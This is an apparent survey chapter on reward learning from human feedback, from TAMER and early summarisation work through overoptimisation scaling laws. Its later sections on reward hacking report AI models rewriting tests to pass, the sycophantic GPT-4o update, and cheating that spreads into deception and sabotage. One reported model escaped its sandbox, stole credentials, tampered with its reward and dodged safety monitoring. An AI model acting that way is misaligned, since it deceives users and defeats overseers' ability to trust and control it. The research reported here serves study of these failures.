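Researchers first learned rewards from human judgements in games and robotics. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict these signals. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats each signal as an estimate of an action's full value, including its later consequences. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest predicted signal.

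Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, noted that TAMER's tasks were ones an agent could learn relatively quickly. Atari games can take thousands of hours of play, far more than a person could watch. Their solution was to ask about a small sample of the agent's behaviour and let a learned reward judge the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

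1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning updated its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. People compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
3. Training fitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the predicted reward summed over each clip.

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average question, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which was enough for it to learn most of the standard tasks tested without access to the true score. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach new behaviours that nobody had a reward formula for, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

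Two details of the method matter for later work. The method assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95% and one careless answer can add at most about 3.0 to the loss. Without this assumption, the loss has no upper limit. The researchers also kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed, and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. They tried asking people to compare the pairs on which several reward networks disagreed most, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

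The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 extension by Ibarz and colleagues that added human demonstrations and assumed that people would always prefer a demonstration to the agent's own behaviour. That assumption soon proved false in summarisation.

### Translation from simulated and real ratings

Translation researchers were working on a similar problem, because websites that show machine translations can ask users to rate them. Nguyen and colleagues simulated these ratings before collecting real ones. Their program translated a sentence, received one score and updated the policy. The score was a sentence-level version of BLEU, which they distorted to resemble human judgement by rounding it to a few levels, adding random noise, and making the simulated rater harsh or generous. They matched the noise to real data in which several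 people had rated the same translations.

With undistorted scores, one pass through the data raised average sentence BLEU by 2.82 points for German-to-English translation and 1.08 for Chinese-to-English. Rounding the scores to six levels made no difference. Noise as large as that of real raters cut the gains by about 30%. Most degrees of harshness or generosity reduced the gains by less than 10%, although extreme harshness reduced them by up to 35%.

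The simulation didn't test whether this robustness extends to the most dangerous kind of error, in which raters consistently reward something other than quality. Random noise slows training but doesn't change its average direction, because the expected update depends only on the expected reward. Rounding and harsh scoring compress the scale but never rank a worse translation above a better one.

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, found errors in eBay shoppers' ratings of translations. Shoppers had given about 148,000 star ratings to 69,412 product titles translated from English to Spanish, and half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). The annotators also agreed poorly with one another. Shoppers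 might have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

Training on these stars gave a BLEU score of 28.19, the same as training on randomly shuffled stars and slightly below the starting model's 28.38. A second method added a reward model fitted to the stars. It raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points, from 53.93, but BLEU did not improve, and an estimate of the editing needed per hundred words rose from 57.6 to 64.3. The reward model had greatly overrated translations with major faults. This is an early case of a policy gaining learned reward without improving its translations.

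An implicit signal worked better. When shoppers searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, eBay's logs recorded both the query and the title. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the policy for translating titles with words from the shopper's query. They kept a likelihood term in the objective because the policy would otherwise have learned to write only query words. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46.0% for the starting model to 68.1%.

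However, a policy trained on the same logged translations without the queries as rewards already reached 63.2%. Its BLEU score was 34.39, compared with 34.52 with the query reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on translated product titles, and the feedback mainly improved word choice.

A companion study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), examined how to collect more reliable judgements. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement between students was low for both methods, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting for how each student used the scale raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Students found comparisons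 slightly easier, but had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad.

They then fitted a reward model to each kind of judgement and trained a translation policy against it. The starting policy had a BLEU score of 27.0. The reward model fitted to comparisons raised it to 27.8, and the one fitted to ratings raised it to 28.1. Training directly on the 800 ratings, without a reward model, reached only 27.5. The reward model probably did better because it can score an unlimited number of new translations.

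The small number of rated translations limited these results more than the human judges' errors did. A reward model fitted to error-free BLEU scores for the same 800 translations did hardly better, at 28.2, whereas an unlimited supply of such scores raised the policy's score to 32.5. To supplement the small dataset, the team also trained the reward models on 90,000 other translations labelled with BLEU, and drew 80% of the training batches from these. The main results include no reward model trained on the BLEU labels alone, so it's unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the human ratings.

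### Dialogue from implicit signals

In conversation, a person's next message can be evidence of how good the previous reply was. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They calculated rewards from the conversations, such as how positive the user's messages were, how much the user typed, how long the conversation lasted and how often the user wrote "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot directly for asking questions and for staying close to the user's meaning.

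The new policy had to learn only from these old conversations, so that the team could test it before the public used it. This is difficult for methods that estimate the future reward of each possible word and choose the word with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance, especially for words that rarely occur in the data, and the policy can't correct them by trying those words. To address this, the team used KL control from Sequence Tutor, which kept the policy close to a pretrained dialogue model.

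The team recruited 90 workers to chat with the trained policies and rate their quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7. The five ratings added up to an average of 11.9 without KL control and 14.7 with the best version of it. The policy without KL control asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The policy with KL control became polite and cheerful.

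Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that users responded more positively to their policies than to the original pretrained model but did not rate the policies' quality higher. The penalty kept reward training from damaging the model, but the rewards apparently captured only part of what makes a conversation good.

The team also trained separate policies on individual rewards. Rewarding positive sentiment in the user's messages gave the highest total rating, 15.4. Using users' up and down votes on replies as the reward gave 13.0, and the team noted that users seldom voted. Each figure had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the rewards is uncertain. As a side effect, the policy rewarded for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful.

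### Summary rewards from human ratings

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to news summaries, where researchers had mostly used ROUGE as the reward. They started from existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles. Each article had one human summary and four machine summaries, including two from Paulus and colleagues' models. Five workers had rated each summary.

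ROUGE is good at ranking whole systems by their average scores, but reward training depends on scores for individual summaries. For these, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was only 0.29. Of the summaries classed as good by their ROUGE-1 scores, using a threshold the team had set, people judged 39% to be good.

The team built its reward model by training a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language network that turned the article and the summary into lists of numbers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, and 56% of the summaries it picked out were good. It did slightly better when the team converted the ratings into comparisons between summaries of the same article than when it was trained to predict the ratings themselves. It needed no human-written summary to compare against, so it could score summaries of any news article.

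The fairest test took an existing system and changed only its reward. The system selects sentences by reinforcement learning and rewrites them with a separate network. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The learned reward lowered ROUGE and raised human ratings. The number of summaries with redundant sentences also fell from six to two. The rewriting network still made factual errors. For example, it wrote that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had promised to be on time, when the article said his opponent had.

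In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles, each made of whole sentences taken from the article. A system trained with the learned reward averaged 2.52, against 2.27 for Narayan, Cohen and Lapata's system. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward less well, because Böhm and colleagues also used a different learning method and added a small bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

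### GPT-2 and four-way choices

Ziegler and colleagues, working at the same time, combined a learned reward with a large pretrained language model. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, which was large in 2019 and is tiny by the standards of 2026. The method had four steps:

1. Sample four texts for each prompt from the reference model and ask a labeler to choose the best.
2. Fit a reward model to the choices. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number.
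3. Train the policy with PPO on the reward minus a KL penalty, using two million sampled texts.
4. In some runs, continue to collect choices between the policy's newest texts and retrain the reward model on them.

With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(b\text{ is chosen})=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where x is the prompt and y₀ to y₃ are the four texts. If one text has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the probability that a labeler chooses it is 48%. Offering four options saves effort, because the labeler has to read the prompt only once.

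An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Even good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy changed. Careless labelers could pass quality checks by mostly answering 7 or 8. These problems help explain why the team preferred comparisons, although Kreutzer and colleagues had found ratings more useful in their translation study. Raters in that study scored a fixed set of texts once, which made it easy to adjust for each person's habits.

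The team trained the reward model and the policy as separate networks. Attempts to share weights failed because the policy trained on two million texts while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. In the runs on writing style, the program raised the penalty's coefficient β by up to 2% per update when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

The penalty also helped define the task. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

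### Positive sentiment and vivid description

The first two tasks were to continue book excerpts, one in a positive and happy way and the other in a vividly descriptive way. The team trained each policy with 5,000 human choices, then compared its continuations of 1,024 excerpts with those of other models, taking the majority vote of three labelers.

Labelers preferred the sentiment policy to the untuned model 88% of the time, according to the table of human evaluations. The paper's introduction gives 86%, which is the table's figure for descriptiveness. Policies trained with 20,000 choices did no better than those trained with 5,000.

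Labelers also preferred the sentiment policy in 77% of comparisons with a policy rewarded by a classifier of Amazon product reviews. The samples suggest this was because the classifier had learned to recognise positive reviews, which was close to what the team wanted but not the same. In one story, a character rises calmly to her feet to face a man called Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy continued with text that sounds like a review, "I love this. I love this whole room." The policy trained on human choices wrote something more like a happy moment in a story, "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back."

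The team also used the review classifier to test the method against a known target. They simulated a labeler who always chose the text that the classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 such choices, the policy reached nearly the same classifier score as one trained directly on the classifier.

A policy trained on the classifier's score without the KL penalty produced gibberish. Whatever the excerpt, it wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such texts an average score of 8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced more varied gibberish with the same average score, so the penalty kept the text readable by holding the policy close to the reference model, not only by keeping its output random.

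### Summarisers that learned to copy

The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The main policies used 60,000 labels, and new ones were collected throughout training. The table shows how often labellers preferred these policies' summaries to the alternatives.

| 60,000-label policy compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
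| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries, then trained with 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Policy trained with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Policy trained with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The results vary erratically with the number of labels, which suggests considerable noise between training runs. The last two rows are more informative. They show that the policy beats human summaries nearly every time but loses to the opening of the text, so it probably does not write excellent summaries.

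The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It had some skill in choosing what to copy. It reused the first three words of 28.3% of all Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of those that began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The untuned model also skipped such openings, so this skill may not have come from the reward.

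Ziegler and colleagues gave two readings of the result. On the first, copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Their instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, its summaries were accurate when it did, and training reinforced the habit. The team checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset and counted those that made only claims supported by the source:

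| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained with 60,000 labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly, so labelers had good reason to prefer the copier to them.

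The second reading is that labelers used copying as a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true. This would explain why they preferred even the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit posts and 89% to 11% on news articles. The team concluded that the labelers had evaluated something different from the quality it wanted the policy to learn.

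Both readings are probably partly right. Some of the Reddit references were poor, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so it isn't surprising that labelers rejected them. Their preference for copied sentences over the news references is harder to explain unless they were taking a shortcut. Offering labelers accurate paraphrases alongside copied sentences would have helped separate the two readings.

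### How often labelers agreed

The team measured agreement by giving some questions to several people. The table shows how often two people chose the same one of four texts.

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the table lists those figures for pairs of labelers.

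Even researchers who shared an understanding of the task disagreed on nearly two questions in five. A summary can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but clumsy, and people weigh such faults differently. The team suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction instead, since people who disagree about which of two problems is worse may still agree that both exist.

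On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed more with one another than with the researchers. This fits the second reading, in which labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not intend, but the evidence is only suggestive because the margins of error are up to five points. Collecting more labels can average out random disagreement without correcting a shared standard that is wrong.

### The value of fresh labels

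A reward model trained only on the reference model's texts may be unreliable on the new kinds of text the policy learns to write. The team therefore compared policies trained with fresh labels against policies trained only with labels on the reference model's texts. For the two style tasks, fresh labels made no difference. For summarisation, labelers preferred the policy with fresh labels 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, according to the table of human evaluations, but the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.

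The style policies needed few labels and may have stayed closer to texts that the reward model could judge. But the team ran few repetitions, so part of the difference in summarisation could be due to chance.

Using fresh labels meant retraining the reward model 19 times during each run, and a fault in data collection, reward training or policy training could stop all three. Quality control was also harder, because the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeler's answers by the time anyone noticed. The team recommended collecting labels in batches, by training a policy against a fixed reward model, gathering judgements of its texts, retraining the reward model and repeating the process.

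### A reversed sign

A coding error showed that the KL penalty can keep a policy's text natural without preventing it from learning the wrong goal. The policy was supposed to maximise the reward r minus the KL penalty, but a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training minimised r while still holding the policy close to natural language. The optimal policy for that objective is proportional to ρ · exp(−r/β), which is ordinary language weighted towards whatever the labelers liked least.

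The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run that was going wrong, a safeguard modelled on the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

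## Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what its designers wanted to measure. The reward matches the designers' purpose on most ordinary text, but not on the texts that training makes common. An early example is the policy that padded its summaries with fragments to raise ROUGE. The reversed-sign bug was not reward hacking, because it made the training program optimize for the wrong thing.

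### What counts as hacking

Reward hacking differs from failed training, in which the measured reward doesn't rise, as happened when REINFORCE started from random weights. It also differs from a deliberate trade-off, in which the developers know what they are giving up. Mudgal and colleagues' length penalty made replies somewhat less helpful, but they had chosen to accept that in exchange for shorter replies.

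Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the learned reward but lowers true quality. Reward hacking can occur without it. For example, training might make summaries more accurate but also add filler that the reward model overrates. The summaries may be better overall, even though part of the gain in reward comes from the filler.

Skalse and colleagues proposed a narrower, formal definition in 2022. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as saying that hacking occurs only when optimising an imperfect reward lowers expected performance under the true reward. The summaries with filler would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

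Skalse and colleagues also asked when two rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising one can never lower the other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that, apart from trivial cases, both rewards must rank all policies in the same order. Hardly any practical reward meets that condition, so nearly all are hackable in principle. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find a policy that raises one reward and lowers the other.

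### Copying, length and passing tests

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers earned high rewards by copying. The reward model had learned to predict what labelers chose, and PPO raised the model's score, so both worked as intended. The copying was a legitimate trade-off if labelers chose copied sentences for their accuracy, but if they were saving effort, it was reward hacking caused by the labelers or their instructions.

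Length is harder to judge, because a longer summary can include more of the original, so raters may be right, up to a point, to prefer one. But a reward model can score length more highly than its raters do. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having people improve summaries with small edits. The table shows how often other people, and a reward model with 6.7 billion weights, preferred the edited version.

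| Effect of the edit | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model did as well as people when the improved summary was longer, but ten points worse than people when it was shorter. A policy trained on this reward can therefore gain from writing longer summaries, both because raters prefer them and because the reward model's error favors them.

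When a program passes its tests without solving the task, the fault is in the reward, because the tests score it the same as a real solution and no rater is there to notice. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied programming tasks in which a model could rewrite the tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving problems legitimately, and later cheated successfully. The loophole existed from the start, but training could reinforce cheating only once the model was able to do it successfully.

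The optimiser can also cause failures. Khalifa and colleagues' penalised policy, for example, kept repeating a sentence that its objective did not favour. In the copying, length and test cases, by contrast, the optimiser did raise its reward.

### What Stiennon and colleagues changed after 2019

Several changes in the 2020 paper concerned how researchers worked with labelers. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches, instead of doing both during a training run. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and kept checking agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures are for choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, so they are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures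 for choices among four.

The models were also larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. Each policy started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries, and that model also served as the reference for the KL penalty. The dataset contained 123,169 Reddit posts with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a range chosen to limit the influence of length. The team released 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

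Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the policy's size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The larger policy reached about 70%, and 45% of its summaries got the top mark for overall quality, up from 20% before reward training. Heavy copying did not return, as measured by how many word pairs a summary shared with the post in the same order. The larger policy scored 46.0% on this measure, slightly below the 48.9% of the model it started from.

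The policies wrote longer summaries than the references. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the policy behind each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. The larger policy's win rate fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size. The correction doesn't separate useful extra information from padding, so if the extra length was mostly useful, the remaining two thirds is a cautious estimate of the improvement.

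The results show that the copying seen in 2019 was avoidable. The team changed the labelling, the models and the training details together, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

### Rated quality rose and then fell

Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately over-optimised a reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the preference rate fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy in the series had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the paper's final policies.

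In best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples, human ratings peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level when outputs were selected for ROUGE than when they were selected for a learned reward.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on 57% of pairs written by the imitation-trained model but only 50%, or chance, on pairs written by the reward-trained policy. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70% to 62%. But labelers' agreement with one another fell from 71% to 60%, so the reward model's drop is probably more because the summaries were closer in quality than because the policy exploited the reward model.

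### Gao's gold reward model

Plotting this rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model in place of people. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project and treat its score, the gold reward, as the truth.
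2. Use it to choose the better text in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Fit smaller reward models, called proxies, to these choices. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion weights.
4. Optimise against a proxy with PPO or best-of-n, and measure the gold reward of the resulting texts.

They wrote the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

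The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Zero on the scale is the initial policy's average gold reward, and one unit is the standard deviation of gold rewards.

For best-of-1,000, the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 0.999, or 5.91 nats, so its square root, d, is 2.43. With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward is 2.43 × (1 − 0.49), or 1.25, almost exactly its peak at d = a/(2b) = 2.5. Drawing 60,000 texts raises d to 3.16 but lowers the gold reward to 1.16, even though the proxy's score keeps rising.

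Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the texts and to overoptimise them, but it eventually reached a higher peak. A given number of nats therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Stiennon and colleagues had already found some evidence of this. At equal average reward, their PPO and best-of-n summaries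 were about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the reference model.

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies before the gold reward fell, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty again had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

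### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguished two ways this can happen. In the milder one, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. If the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, a text that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in gold reward. Selecting for the proxy then raises the gold reward by less than it raises the proxy score, but more selection never makes the texts worse on average.

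A fall therefore needs another explanation, and they thought the main one was that optimisation produces texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy gives long answers high scores even when extra length no longer helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

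This suggests retraining the reward model on the policy's new texts. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds with a fresh reward model each time, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

$$b\,d\log k$$

The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation, but it is consistent with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that fresh labels helped in summarisation.

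The main limitation of the experiment is that it treats the gold reward model as correct by definition. It measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labeled its data, but not whether the gold model itself departs from what the developer wanted. If human labelers reward copying, a gold model fitted to their choices would give higher scores to text that copies more.

### What later work found about the laws

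Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on human comparisons. It relies on a formula that expresses the reward through the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in DPO and two related methods, even without a separate reward model. They used the Reddit task, with GPT-4 as the judge. With weak KL constraints, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

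Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and then a fall in quality more strongly than they support either equation. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length during training. The correction changed where quality peaked but did not prevent the decline, which shows that the policies were exploiting more than length.

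Korbak, Perez and Buckley had left open why reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues give a simple explanation. If the quality of texts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n texts is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean when n is large. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows like log n, so the gain grows like the square root of the divergence. They proved that no policy can do better than this in their model, and that the number of human comparisons, M, sets a second limit:

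$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible texts that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, and moving more than 7.6 nats from the reference model can't raise the limit. The result explains the initial rise and why it must level off, but a limit on the gain doesn't by itself explain a fall.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. Returns to more labels diminish quickly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted finished texts and did not train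 a policy, so the law still needs testing with reinforcement learning and with people.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward in best-of-n sampling can change direction at most once as n grows. Under those conditions, a developer who sees quality begin to fall can't expect a larger n to restore it.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better warning sign of reward hacking than KL divergence. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, they tracked the main directions in which training changed the model's weights. These directions shifted much more in runs where the model hacked the reward than in clean runs. Restricting updates to the main directions from a clean run delayed hacking on mathematics problems.

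### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for a sycophantic ChatGPT update. Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combined many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed the use of memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting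 sycophancy. User votes can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the effect.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. Automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the strength of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

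Researchers had already documented this kind of failure by 2020, though not at this scale. The people giving feedback were judging something other than what the developer wanted to improve, as with eBay's star ratings. Part of what they rewarded was harmless or useful in moderation, as with length. The user trial could not expose the problem because it measured much the same approval as the reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the votes, so it is uncertain how much the votes contributed to the failure.

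### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

When the summarisation models of 2019 and 2020 exploited their rewards, the only result was worse summaries. Researchers have since found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks during training can also misbehave in situations unrelated to programming.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in programming environments from its own production runs also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The researchers first gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits, either in its instructions or through further training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the exploits. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes deception and sabotage among the effects, and says that strict instructions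 against cheating made matters worse. This is plausibly because rewarding a model for cheating against explicit instructions also rewards disobedience. Some developers therefore try inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training permit the exploit.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. All four learned to cheat in most runs when their instructions described the exploits but told the models not to use them. The wider effects were less consistent. One model with 7 billion weights framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its overall misalignment score was only 12.8%. In another setting, the largest model's score improved. Two of the models also became more misaligned after training on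 the invented documents, before any reward training, which had not happened in Anthropic's study.

Researchers found that models trained with the KL penalty more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This unexpected side effect fits what the penalty does, since it keeps the model close to the reference model, which would usually write honest-sounding reasoning. The mismatch makes cheating harder to detect by reading the reasoning.

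EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to induce reward hacking through reinforcement learning in smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for exploits.

The strongest evidence so far comes from a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. They regard the resulting model as a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce without serious efforts to prevent hacking. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around safety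 monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

The model behaved well when there was no evident grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave, and the team found no sign of self-preservation or of plans beyond the current task. Its behavior seemed aimed at scoring highly on that task. This makes the problem narrower but harder to find, because results on ordinary alignment tests mostly looked normal. The comparison with the earlier version shows that the training caused the attacks, but not how much was due to cheating and how much to the large amount of reinforcement learning on hard tasks. Separating the two would require a second model trained equally long with the loopholes closed.

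Released models still cheat, though less than their predecessors on some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of an Anthropic system card, gives results for programming problems that have no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% when told not to. Since cheating is the only way to pass these tests, the rates on ordinary work are probably lower.

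## Fluency collapse and loss of variety

Reward hacking sometimes damages the language, as in the ROUGE-trained summaries that broke into fragments. But papers on "degenerate" or "collapsed" text describe four problems, and not all of them involve an exploited reward. A model can fall into repetitive loops when the decoding program searches for its most probable text. A policy can stop writing grammatical sentences under reward optimisation. A policy's words can also drift into a private code that another network can still interpret. Finally, a policy can write fluent text that is nearly the same every time.

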